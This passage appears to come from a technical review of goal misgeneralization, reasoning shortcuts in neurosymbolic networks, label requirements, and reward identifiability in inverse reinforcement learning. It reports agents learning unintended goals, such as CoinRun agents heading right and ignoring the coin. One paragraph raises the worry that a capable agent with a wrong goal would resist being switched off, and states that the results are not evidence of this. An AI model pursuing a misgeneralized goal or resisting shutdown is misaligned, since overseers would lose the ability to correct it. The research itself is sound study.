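The alternative methods train agents on the levels where they could improve their scores the most. An agent's *regret* in a level is the difference between the best possible expected score and its own. If distinguishing levels are rare, an agent that always goes to the dish has a low average regret, but its regret in one of those levels can be 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Minimax expected regret* selects the policy with the lowest expected regret under the worst possible distribution of levels.

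Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective prevents goal misgeneralization within the set of available levels:

1. If the agent can see everything relevant about a level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level.
3. Its average score is therefore within ε of the best possible for any distribution of these levels, including the one it meets in deployment.

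In practice, a second program keeps a store of training levels and estimates the agent's regret in each. If the agent ignores the cheese, the rare levels with the cheese away from the dish have high regret, so the program keeps them and the agent trains on them repeatedly. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the stored levels, for example by moving walls.

In almost every setting, these programs selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original distribution. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret values worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, the smallest being one level in 100,000.

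Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score, which the experimenters could compute for these small mazes. A more practical method substitutes the highest score the agent has achieved in the level. This worked badly with keys and chests, because agents rarely achieved a high score by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the program underestimated the regret in those levels. ACCEL then did worse than domain randomization.

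A more basic limit is that selection can't amplify levels that never occur. When the original distribution had no distinguishing levels, standard ACCEL failed because its alterations never separated the cheese from the dish or the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let it place these objects independently, it produced the missing levels and training succeeded. But if the cheese is on the dish in every level that the generator and the alterations can produce, a policy of going to the dish has zero regret and so satisfies the minimax criterion. The theorem gives no guarantee for levels outside that set. Someone has to think of letting the cheese and the dish appear apart, though they needn't know that the dish is the goal agents tend to learn.

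The method also needs a correct reward in the distinguishing levels, which may be the unusual cases that designers forgot. The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose two levels look identical but require opposite actions, with the right action scoring 1 and the wrong one 0. Any policy will have an average regret of at least 0.5 on an equal mix of the two. A minimax policy could then have a regret of 0.5 in some other level where it could easily have done better, because only the worst case counts.

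Selecting levels by lowest score instead of highest regret did not work when Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner task. For most training distributions, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the stored levels. The agents learned almost nothing. Selecting by highest regret avoids this problem because an impossible level has a regret of 0.

Choosing environments carefully can also help an observer infer an unknown reward, but here the reward is known and the agent still has to learn it.

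### What symmetry permits and what training selects

Xu compared the shortcuts that symmetry permits with those that training produces. The networks learned to read pairs of handwritten digits from feedback only on the digits' sum or product. For each task, Xu tested ten networks, each trained from a different seed, on the same 2,000 pairs. The networks read about 97 per cent correctly.

Xu then looked for shortcuts, where a network misread a pair of digits but still got the right answer. There were none for sums and 94 for products, all when the product was 0. This was the only answer Xu had flagged on theoretical grounds. Of the possible answers, 49 can come from more than one pair of digits. For 48 of these, the pairs form a single orbit, but the pairs with a product of 0 form three.

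Symmetry did not predict exactly where the networks would go wrong. Of the 94 shortcuts, 66 stayed within an orbit and 28 crossed from one to another. When all the pairs are in one orbit, shortcuts can still occur, but each must lead to another pair in that orbit, which makes symmetry look more predictive than it was.

The same network read both digits, so a consistent relabelling would have to treat both positions alike and could not turn (1, 1) into (0, 2). Under this stricter condition, 12 of the 48 answers also have pairs in more than one orbit. Errors on those answers could therefore cross between orbits, as they did at 0, but there were no shortcuts in 12,000 tests on them.

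A 0 makes the other digit irrelevant to the product. If a network assigns a 99 per cent probability to the first digit being 0, it assigns at least 99 per cent to a product of 0, however it reads the second digit, so training barely corrects that second reading. When the product is 0, misreading one digit can therefore leave the answer unchanged, whereas any other product stays the same only if the network misreads both digits in ways that cancel out.

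Xu checked how much this explains by simulating networks that made random, independent mistakes at the same rates as the real ones. In the simulation, 99.9 per cent of shortcuts also occurred at 0, so the structure of multiplication is enough to explain their location. But the simulation produced only 6.2 shortcuts per seed and the trained networks 9.4, which suggests that training produces more shortcuts than independent mistakes would.

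Xu also changed the rule so that 7 had the role of 0, and retrained the networks. All 33 shortcuts then occurred where the answer was 7. Using a separate network for each digit, which allows more relabellings, made little difference. This setup produced 101 shortcuts for products, all at 0, and one for sums, where a network read (2, 7) as (7, 2).

These networks had learned the digits well, so their shortcuts were occasional errors rather than a wrong assignment of meanings, such as treating every pedestrian as a red light. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the mouse experiments about which wrong goal an agent will adopt. But both show that predicting what a system learns requires facts about the learner and the task as well as a list of symmetric alternatives. In the cheese task, the symmetry allowed either goal, and the number of dish grids strongly affected which one the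 agents learned.

### Goals or habits

One might object that none of these agents has a goal. The CoinRun agent is a network that turns each image into an action, and perhaps it has only learned habits such as moving right and jumping over obstacles. If so, saying that its goal is to reach the end of the level would describe those habits without explaining them.

Some of the evidence supports this. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Yet when they made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. If the agent had a single goal, it isn't clear which of the two contained it. Ramanauskas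 and Şimşek also found that some agents reached an object in an average of 38 steps when both objects were invisible, compared with 96 for a random agent. Those agents must have had some useful routine that didn't depend on seeing a target.

The agents' behavior in the mazes is harder to explain by habit alone. To reach a corner or a gem in a new maze, an agent often has to move away from it first, and it is hard to describe what these moves have in common without mentioning the destination.

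Langosco and colleagues tested their definition, which compares how probable a behavior is under a reward maximizer and under a fixed routine, in a small grid world. A path to the goal's former location was millions of times more probable under a reward maximizer than under a fixed routine. A path that followed a memorized route and then wandered at random was more probable under a fixed routine. But the only candidate goals were the squares of the grid, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments and that a good prior over goals is hard to choose.

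Much of the argument holds whether trained agents have goals or only habits. The results about symmetric training concern weights and outputs, so they apply equally to habits. The minimax regret theorem limits how badly an agent can score, whatever produces its behaviour. Training levels that never separate the cheese from the dish don't determine what the agent will do when they are apart, and a bad habit can lose the agent as many points as a wrong goal.

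Predictions about new means to the same end do depend on whether the agent has a goal or a habit. If the only route to the right-hand end of a CoinRun level began with a long detour to the left, an agent whose goal was to reach that end would look for the detour, while one with a habit of moving right would get stuck. The worry that a capable agent with the wrong goal would resist being switched off also depends on this distinction, because the agent would have to find ways to protect its goal that training never taught it. The CoinRun and maze results are not evidence that an agent would do this.

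## Labels and added constraints that settle the concepts

If rules and correct decisions leave several interpretations open, the obvious remedy is to label some of the network's inputs with what they show. A person usually has to supply these labels, which is expensive, so we want to know how few are enough.

### How many labels an orbit needs

In the example of the piles of digit images, suppose that the valid mappings are one-to-one and form a single orbit. Every valid mapping is then the intended mapping φ* followed by some automorphism σ. A label for pile n gives the digit φ*(n) that it shows. The mapping σ∘φ* is consistent with this label exactly when σ fixes that digit. After several labels, the remaining mappings correspond to the automorphisms that fix every labelled digit, so only φ* remains exactly when the identity is the only such automorphism. Group theorists call a set of points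 with this property a *base*. The smallest number of labels that can single out φ* is therefore the size of the smallest base.

- In the modulo-3 problem, the automorphisms are rotations, and no rotation except the identity fixes any digit. One label is enough.
- In the sum problem, every automorphism keeps 0 paired with 3 and 1 paired with 2. A label for 0 therefore settles 3 as well, but we can still swap 1 and 2, so we need a second label for one of them. Labels for 0 and 3 would not do.
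- In Sudoku, every permutation of the nine digits is an automorphism. Seven labels leave two digits that we can swap, so we need eight.

An automorphism maps a base to another base, so whether a given set of piles is enough doesn't depend on which valid mapping is the intended one. We can therefore choose the piles in advance, since waiting for earlier answers has no advantage.

Takemura and colleagues prove bounds on the number of labels needed, which also hold when the valid mappings don't form a single orbit. With k shortcuts and r possible digits, we need at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up, because each label has at most r possible values and q labels can therefore distinguish at most r^q mappings. We never need more labels than there are disputed piles, meaning piles on which some valid mappings disagree.

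| Problem | Valid mappings | Lower bound | Labels needed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sums | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sudoku digits | 362,880 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The lower bound is too low for Sudoku because a one-to-one mapping can't use a digit twice. The first answer has nine possible values, the second has eight, and so on, so seven answers distinguish at most 181,440 mappings, half of all possible mappings. For one-to-one mappings, the upper bound is always at least one too high because only one digit is left for the last disputed pile.

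When the valid mappings don't form a single orbit, labelling a base may not be enough. If we add the constraint φ(n₀) ≠ 2 to the modulo-3 problem, two valid mappings remain and the only automorphism is the identity. The empty set is then a base, but we still need one label to tell the two mappings apart. In general, every shortcut must get at least one labelled pile wrong.

These counts are labels per pile, and they apply only if the network has already sorted its images correctly. The self-driving car in the earlier example has no such piles, because its network can treat each combination of concepts separately. Labelling a scene with only a pedestrian reduces the 27 interpretations to 9. Also labelling one with only a red light reduces them to 3, and adding one with both leaves only the correct interpretation. Marconato and colleagues point out that in the worst case we need labels for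 every combination of concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, that is about 2.1 million combinations. A network that processes each object separately needs far fewer labels, because what it learns about pedestrians in one scene carries over to others.

### Repairing a set of constraints

We can also treat a label as an extra constraint that pins one of the network's outputs to its intended value. Takemura and colleagues give a greedy algorithm that adds such pins until no shortcut is left:

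1. Search for a valid mapping other than the intended one. If there is none, stop.
2. Otherwise, pick an output on which this shortcut differs from the intended mapping.
3. Pin that output to its intended value, and return to step 1.

Each round removes at least one shortcut and never removes the intended mapping, so k rounds are always enough. Takemura and colleagues compared this algorithm with random pinning on their eight benchmarks. They allowed mappings that are not one-to-one and set a limit of 100 rounds.

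| Benchmark | Outputs | Pins, greedy | Pins, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 | failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | failed | failed |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | failed | 7.1 on average, in 80% of runs |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The arithmetic tasks need few labels to repair because their constraints link the digits tightly. In MNIST-Half, for example, both shortcuts misread 2, 3 and 4, so using a label to fix the reading of any one of these digits removes both shortcuts. For BDD-OIA and the reduced version of Kandinsky, the algorithm fixed every output this way, so the rules saved no labels. These tests used only a few made-up examples, and fewer labels might be enough with the full training data.

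The failure on SDD-OIA is puzzling. A shortcut can't differ from the intended mapping on an output that is already pinned, so every round pins a new output. With 21 outputs, the algorithm should finish after at most 21 pins. The 100 rounds should therefore have been enough even if each pin eliminated few mappings, which is the explanation Takemura and colleagues suggest. The same argument applies to the greedy algorithm's failure on CLE4EVR, which has only eight outputs. Both failures probably reflect the encoding or the implementation, so I would not take them as evidence that the tasks can't be repaired.

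The greedy algorithm may use more pins than necessary. Suppose a network gives three yes-or-no outputs for a scene, the correct outputs are (no, no, no), and the shortcuts are (yes, no, yes) and (no, yes, yes). Pinning the third output alone removes both shortcuts, but the algorithm may find the first shortcut and pin the first output, then find the second shortcut and pin the second output.

Finding the smallest repair is hard because the chosen pins must together rule out every shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove this for candidate constraints that each pin several outputs. They start with no other constraints, so any unpinned output can take any value, and a repair works only if its candidates cover all the outputs. Choosing the fewest candidates is then the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard. Their proof does not apply when each candidate pins only one output, but the problem is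 still NP-hard. We can write constraints that allow only the intended mapping and a chosen list of shortcuts, each wrong on a chosen set of outputs. The smallest repair is then the smallest set of outputs that includes at least one from each of these sets, and finding it is another standard NP-hard problem.

For small tasks this hardly matters. With eight outputs there are only 256 sets of pins, and at half a second per check we could try them all in about two minutes. With 21 outputs it would take about 12 days.

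### Knowing what to ask

Someone who can list the valid mappings can choose to ask about a concept on which they differ. In the sum problem, the eight mappings give every pile four possible digits, so we can start with any pile. If we learn that n₀ shows 0, only (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3) remain. These match on n₀ and n₃, so we ask about n₁ or n₂, and the answer leaves only one mapping. Takemura and colleagues call this uncertainty sampling. It becomes impractical when the list is very long, as it is for the driving tasks.

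The network's own uncertainty could replace the list if the network spread its probability evenly over the interpretations that fit, because it would then be uncertain about the unsettled concepts. Ordinary training does not produce such networks. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained DeepProbLog, a neurosymbolic system, on MNIST-Half. It predicted over 90 per cent of the sums correctly but only about 43 per cent of the concepts. Its *calibration error* on the concepts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 69 percentage points, so it was almost fully confident in concept predictions that were mostly wrong.

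The BEARS method trained several networks one after another. Each had to get the sums right but predict the concepts differently from the average of the earlier networks. Where the data settled a concept, the networks had to agree. Where they disagreed, averaging their predictions lowered the confidence. This reduced the calibration error from 69 to 37 points on MNIST-Half and from 84 to 58 on BDD-OIA.

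Marconato and colleagues also tested whether the model's uncertainty estimates were useful for choosing which objects to label. On Kandinsky, they started with ten labelled red squares and then requested labels for the objects whose concepts the model predicted with the most uncertainty. Concept accuracy passed 90 per cent after 50 requests with BEARS, but levelled off at about 75 per cent without it, no better than when objects were chosen at random.

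### Why one network usually cannot express the doubt

Many neurosymbolic systems assume that concepts are independent and multiply their separate probabilities, which makes reasoning faster. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption almost always prevents a system from spreading its belief over shortcuts. In the paper's example, a network sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and learns only whether they differ. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout leaves every answer the same. All 20 training runs learned to give the right answers, but 11 learned the swapped digits.

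When the digits differ, a suitably uncertain network would give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 50 per cent each, so each digit on its own would be 0 or 1 with equal probability. But a network that treats the digits as independent must multiply these probabilities, which gives 25 per cent to each of the four pairs, including (0, 0) and (1, 1). It would then put only 50 per cent on the answer "different", although it could have been certain of that answer.

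van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent concepts can express the doubt without spoiling the answers only if the alternatives for each scene fix some concepts and leave the others completely free. The concept "follow" in the driving rule is free in this sense, because it never affects the outcome. Few interesting ambiguities are like this. BEARS avoids the problem because an average of independent networks need not be independent: if one network reads (0, 1) and another reads (1, 0), their average gives each pair 50 per cent.

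A single network can also express the doubt if it has a separate output for each pair of digits. van Krieken and colleagues trained one with a loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over all pairs consistent with the answer, and it learned the 50–50 split. But the same loss hurt accuracy in a task where the training labels gave only whether at least one digit was 0. This task has no shortcuts for a network that reads each digit separately, because the answer "no" occurs only for (1, 1). The network can learn from those examples what a 1 looks like, and then use the rest to learn what a 0 looks like. An ordinary network of this kind read 99.9 per cent of the digits correctly, while the network with an output for each pair read 76 per cent correctly. A third network, which read the second digit in light of its reading of the first, fell from 99.9 to 89 per cent when trained with the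 even-spreading loss. The loss rewards an even spread over (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), even though other examples show how to tell these pairs apart.

### Averaging over the symmetry group

If we know the symmetries, we can compute the uniform distribution over an orbit directly by averaging one trained network's predictions over the symmetry group. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, observe that this is the only distribution over the orbit that every symmetry leaves unchanged. For any two members of the orbit, some symmetry maps one to the other, so an unchanged distribution must give them the same probability.

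In the main experiment, a network saw a digit from 0 to 5 and was told only whether it was 0, one of {1, 2}, or one of {3, 4, 5}. Swapping digits within a group leaves these labels unchanged, so there are 1 × 2 × 6 = 12 symmetries. If the network gives 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, averaging over the symmetries gives each of them one third. The three probabilities still add up to 1, so the network's answer about the group doesn't change. Across 20 networks, averaging reduced the calibration error on the five ambiguous digits from 59 percentage points to 1.3. The error was 10 points with a version of BEARS that used five networks, and 5 points with the even-spreading loss.

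This comparison favours averaging, because averaging is given the correct group, while BEARS has to find the alternatives by training. When Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf supplied a group that also mixed 0 with 1 and 2, answer accuracy fell from 99.6 to 83.5 per cent. The calibration error stayed below 1 point, because a network that gives each of three digits a probability of one third is right a third of the time. A drop in answer accuracy therefore shows that the group is wrong, even when the calibration error is low.

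The effect of averaging also depends on which changes count as symmetries. If any rearrangement of whole scenes that preserves the decision counts, the car's three "stop" scenes (a pedestrian, a red light or both) form an orbit and each gets one third. But the same choice would discard correct readings in the task about whether at least one digit is 0. If only relabellings of each concept's values count, as in Xu's analysis, averaging keeps those readings. It also leaves the car's network as overconfident as before, because the driving rule then has no symmetry except the identity.

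Knowing the exact probability of each digit for each pile isn't enough to determine how many labels we need. In the modulo-3 problem, each pile is equally likely to show 0, 1 or 2, and we need one label. If all six permutations of the three digits were allowed, these probabilities would be the same, but we would need two labels. To distinguish the two cases, we need the probabilities of complete mappings, which include how the piles depend on one another.

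### Remedies that need fewer labels

Sometimes we can settle the concepts by adding constraints, without labelling any concepts. Marconato and colleagues discuss a network trained on two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the network reads each image separately, 10 × 6 = 60 readings of the four digits fit both sums. Adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, because 5 + 5 = 10 settles 5, which settles 4 and 3, and 3 settles 2.

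Another option is to train on several tasks at once, though a second task helps only if its answer can change while the first task's answer stays the same. If the network must also report whether the first digit is larger, 15 readings remain. If it must report the product instead, 4 remain. Neither the sum nor the product depends on the order of the digits, so the network could still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, although Marconato and colleagues say that these two tasks together leave only the intended reading. Training on all three tasks does leave only that reading.

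Extra rules can also settle the concepts in some tasks. Marconato and colleagues suggest giving the car's network the rule that a red light and a green light never appear together. If the training data include scenes with both a pedestrian and a green light, this rule separates red lights from pedestrians. For addition, any rule of this kind that helped would change what addition means.

One can also require the network to redraw each image from the concepts it reports. A network that reports both 2 and 5 as 4 will fail, because the reported 4 doesn't determine which digit to draw. A network that consistently swaps two digits can still redraw them, so reconstruction prevents merging but not permutation. Once only permutations are left, labeling a base is enough to correct the names. Reconstruction is much less practical for street scenes, where the network would have to redraw everything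 around the pedestrian too.

Evidence on these remedies is limited and mixed. In a table of published results, Marconato and colleagues list both direct labels on the concepts and *prototypes* as preventing all shortcuts in the arithmetic, Kandinsky and CLEVR tasks. The prototype method uses a few labelled examples of each concept and classifies new inputs by their similarity to them. Reconstruction and training on several tasks each worked in arithmetic, but the table has no results for them on other tasks. Four methods, including direct labels, have results on BDD-OIA, and none prevented all its shortcuts.

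### Who supplies the labels

All these uses of labels assume that someone already applies the concept correctly. The repair algorithm takes the complete intended mapping as input, so we can use it to find which values to pin only if we already know all of them.

Developers could save effort by getting labels from a large pretrained model, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models misidentify even basic concepts. How much this matters depends on whether the errors are independent. If a labeller is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five answers is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the labels came from one of the 11 networks that learned to swap 0 and 1, nearly every label would be wrong in the same way, and asking again would not help. A labeller that learned its concepts from the same ambiguous evidence as the network can pass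 on its own arbitrary choice of what they mean.

People can usually tell a pedestrian from a red light, so labels work well for those concepts. Labels are least available where the network is supposed to outperform people, as in the earlier example of an AI that looks for code errors too subtle for its engineers to find.

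## New environments, comparisons and other data that narrow the reward

People can label a picture of a pedestrian but can rarely say what numerical reward a single step of a task should get, so we usually have to narrow down the reward using an agent's behavior or people's preferences between outcomes. More data of the same kind won't separate rewards that fit that kind of data equally well, so we need data that some of those rewards predict differently.

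### A second discount

In the earlier example, going left from state A earns 1 and ends the episode, going right earns 0 and leads to state B, and leaving B earns 2. Potential shaping with a discount of 0.9 changed these rewards to 1, 4.5 and −3 without affecting behaviour. Now suppose the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and we also observe it when its discount is 0.5.

| Discount | Rewards | Value of left | Value of right | Chance of going right |
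|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Original | 1 | 1.8 | 69% |
| 0.9 | Shaped | 1 | 1.8 | 69% |
| 0.5 | Original | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | Shaped | 1 | 4.5 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3 | 88% |

An agent that goes right half the time under the new discount can't have the shaped rewards. We can also solve for the rewards, writing a for going left, b for going right and c for leaving B. The two percentages give b + 0.9c − a = 0.8 and b + 0.5c − a = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4c = 0.8, so c = 2 and a = b + 1.

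We still don't know a itself. Adding 10 to both rewards in A doesn't change the agent's behavior, because it collects exactly one of them whatever it does. If the agent could also wait in A, its willingness to wait would tell us a too, because how much it loses by waiting depends on how much the options in A are worth.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that observing an entropy-maximizing agent under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines a reward that depends on the state and action, up to a constant added everywhere. One policy is not enough. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers remain free.

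*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "sufficiently different" in terms of potentials. Let the environments have discounts γ and δ, and write E₁ and E₂ for averages over the next state in each. A wrong reward fits both policies if it results from shaping the true one with a potential Φ in the first environment and with a potential Ψ in the second. This requires

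γE₁[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) = δE₂[Ψ(S′)] − Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a. Suitable constant potentials always satisfy this, and they only add a constant to the reward. The environments are sufficiently different if there are no other solutions.

We can check this by computing a rank. The condition consists of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of Φ and Ψ. The constant potentials account for one dimension of solutions, so the data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the equations have rank 2n − 1. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops tests of this kind for two or more experts, including experts who differ only in their discount. It also considers when data from two experts are enough to predict behaviour in a third environment.

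Some rewards fail the test no matter how many discount factors we try. If an agent likes sunshine but cannot affect the weather it experiences, this preference never influences its choices. To detect the preference, we would need an environment where the agent can change the weather it experiences, for example by travelling.

### What new dynamics expose

An experimenter can't set a person's discount but can get the same effect by changing the environment. If going right from A ends the episode with probability 4/9 instead of reaching B, the value of going right becomes b + 0.9 × 5/9 × c = b + 0.5c, as it was with a discount of 0.5.

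This works only if the reward for going right is the same whether or not the agent reaches B. If rewards can depend on the next state, failing to reach B has its own reward, which we would also have to find. In that case, new dynamics let us detect successor redistribution but not potential shaping.

The earlier action has two equally likely outcomes, whose rewards x and y might be 1 and 1 or 3 and −1. If behaviour reveals an expected reward of 1 at these probabilities and −0.6 when they change to 0.1 and 0.9, then x + y = 2 and 0.1x + 0.9y = −0.6, so the rewards are 3 and −1. Identifying the rewards of an action with m possible outcomes requires m independent sets of probabilities. But none of these experiments can detect potential shaping, because it preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics with the same discount. Changing the discount can reveal shaping, but it can't reveal redistribution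 because the probabilities stay the same.

### Choosing the environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines how much an observer could learn by choosing the environments. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally, its task never ends, and rewards depend only on the state. They prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, apart from constant rewards, which are all equivalent. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states are equivalent. They regard this ambiguity as a matter of units. An observer who can set the transition probabilities freely can remove all other ambiguity with a logarithmic number of experiments.

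A binary search shows why so few environments are enough. Suppose we already know which states are best and worst, and assign them rewards of 1 and 0. We make both inescapable. In every other state s, the agent can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst. It stays if R(s) is greater than p. We start with p at 1/2, then try 3/4 if the agent stays or 1/4 if it gambles, and so on. Each state can have its own p, so a single environment halves the uncertainty about every state's reward, and ten environments pin down each reward to within 1/1,024.

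Since no experiment can exclude a constant reward, Amin and Singh require a method to find the right reward only if the agent has preferences. The binary search would assign a definite reward even to an agent that made each choice by tossing a coin. Repeating some of the choices would probably reveal that they were random, but an indifferent agent could also happen to choose consistently.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the reward stays unidentified if a person and a learner share only one environment, even if they act together and the person can actively resolve the learner's doubts.

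### Teaching one reward in several environments

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a teacher who knows the reward, a weighted sum of known features, and wants a learner to infer it. The paper proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave open a wrong reward that feedback in a second environment would rule out. This happens whenever trajectories in the second environment differ in some combination of features that never varies in the first.

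In CoinRun, for example, let the features be reaching the coin and reaching the end wall, with true weights (1, 0). In training, a trajectory reaches both or neither, so it gets the same total reward under the weights (1 − ε, ε) for any ε. If the coin then moves so that an agent may reach only one of them, a learned reward with ε greater than 1/2 favours the wall. The general proof likewise adds to the true weights a direction that makes no difference in the first environment, and scales it up until it reverses a preference in the second.

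Larian and colleagues also sampled 200 layouts of a two-by-three grid with grey and white cells, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five. For each layout, they computed which weights were consistent with all the optimal demonstrations. The range of weights was narrow for some layouts and much wider for others, typically those with more grey cells. These results show that the layout matters a great deal for demonstrations, but they don't test the theorem directly, because the theorem also allows the teacher to use comparisons and other feedback.

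In larger experiments, the researchers used 50 layouts and held out ten for testing. The teacher chose from the rest one at a time, each time taking the layout that added the most new constraints on the reward. In a plain grid world, the rewards learned from these layouts led to optimal behaviour in the held-out ones with every type of feedback. Feedback sampled at random from the training layouts did substantially worse, even though it came from slightly more layouts on average, so the choice of layouts mattered more than their number. But a teacher who knows the true reward can choose well more easily than an observer who is trying to discover it.

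### Comparisons, corrections and stops

A demonstration is informative because it shows the agent choosing one action over every alternative in each state it visits, whereas a comparison shows only which of two trajectories is better. In one small layout, Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed the reward most at every amount of feedback from one to 20 pieces. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, since they can rank two bad trajectories, which an optimal demonstrator would never show.

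Corrections compare trajectories with the same starting state, so they don't show how different starting states compare. Emergency stops compare continuing a trajectory with halting it, so each stop constrains only features that occur in that trajectory. Well-timed stops can still be informative. In a grid with lava, randomly chosen stops were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, while few compared pairs differed in how much lava they touched.

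Comparing responses to different prompts could also resolve the ambiguity in reward models for language models. In the earlier example, one reward model scores the poems above the tax answers and the other scores them below. If people were asked which is the better response to its own prompt, the better poem or the better tax answer, the first model predicts that they would choose the poem 95 per cent of the time, and the second predicts 5 per cent. Asking this question a few times would show which model is right, provided that people can make such judgements consistently.

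The table lists what each addition can reveal, assuming that rewards may depend on the next state and that the choices follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β.

| Additional data | Can expose | Cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent with another discount | Potential shaping | Successor redistribution |
| The same agent with other transition probabilities | Successor redistribution | Potential shaping |
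| Comparisons between different starts | Potentials that differ between starts | Potential shaping with equal Φ at every start |
| Comparisons of single steps | Potential shaping and successor redistribution | Rewards for impossible moves |

### Combining sources

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either source alone, provided each source separates some pair of rewards that the other cannot. The combined data separate every pair that either source separates, so adding either source to the other separates at least one new pair.

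However, they find that most data sources leave similar ambiguity about the reward when all the data comes from one environment. For instance, adding demonstrations to comparisons of complete trajectories doesn't reveal potential shaping with equal potentials at every initial state, because neither source reveals it alone. They suggest collecting data in several environments instead.

### Evidence or choice?

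When we infer a reward from several environments, we assume that the agent has the same reward in all of them. Further data can contradict this assumption. In the two-discount example, the inferred rewards imply that the agent will go right about 60 per cent of the time with a discount of 0.7. If it doesn't, either its reward has changed or we are wrong about its discount or how it makes choices.

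Other methods assume that the reward is simple. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose rewards may change over time, which adds ambiguity at every step. One of their methods provably finds a reward function that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end, keeps the reward constant for as long as possible, and changes it only when no constant reward fits. Another method looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance.

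Suppose someone prefers right to left by 0.8 on Monday and again on Tuesday. Their rewards for left and right might be 0 and 0.8 on both days, or they might rise to 5 and 5.8 on Tuesday because everything is more enjoyable that day. Both possibilities produce the same behaviour, and Shehab and colleagues' method picks the unchanging reward. They justify this choice by Occam's razor and because steadier rewards are easier to interpret. Those are good reasons for choosing a description, but they aren't evidence that the person enjoyed both days equally. We would have evidence for the unchanging reward if we had learned separately that the reward rarely changes, for example because an engineer programmed it once.

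Even without assuming simplicity, the method establishes a minimum number of reward changes. If every explanation of the behaviour requires at least three changes, then the true reward changed at least three times, provided that the agent chooses according to the model.

### Keeping every feasible reward

A learner can keep every reward that fits the data, called the *feasible reward set*, instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses such sets to learn from several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a declared bound on how far their expected return falls short of the best possible. Each bound rules out some rewards, and the learner keeps those that satisfy every bound.

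Suppose we know that going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, but we don't know the reward c for leaving B. One demonstrator goes left and is at most 1 short of the best return, so 0.9c − 1 ≤ 1, and c is at most 2.22. Another goes right and is at most 0.5 short, so 1 − 0.9c ≤ 0.5, and c is at least 0.56. Each demonstrator bounds c on only one side, but together they confine it to between 0.56 and 2.22, a range that includes the true value of 2.

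The result depends heavily on the bounds. If we had declared that the first demonstrator was at most 0.5 short, we would have concluded that c is at most 1.67 and excluded the true value. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared bounds never exclude the truth. When nobody knows the bounds, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, which makes the bounds partly a choice.

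A new demonstrator never enlarges the set, and Kim and colleagues give an exact condition for when it shrinks. A simpler condition that guarantees this is that the newcomer spends a share α of their discounted time on state-action pairs that nobody has yet demonstrated, and has a bound below α divided by the number of pairs already covered. For example, if the others covered 20 pairs and the newcomer spends 40 per cent of their time elsewhere, a bound below 0.02 is enough. This threshold is less strict than it looks because Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to add up to 1 over all pairs, which makes most of them small.

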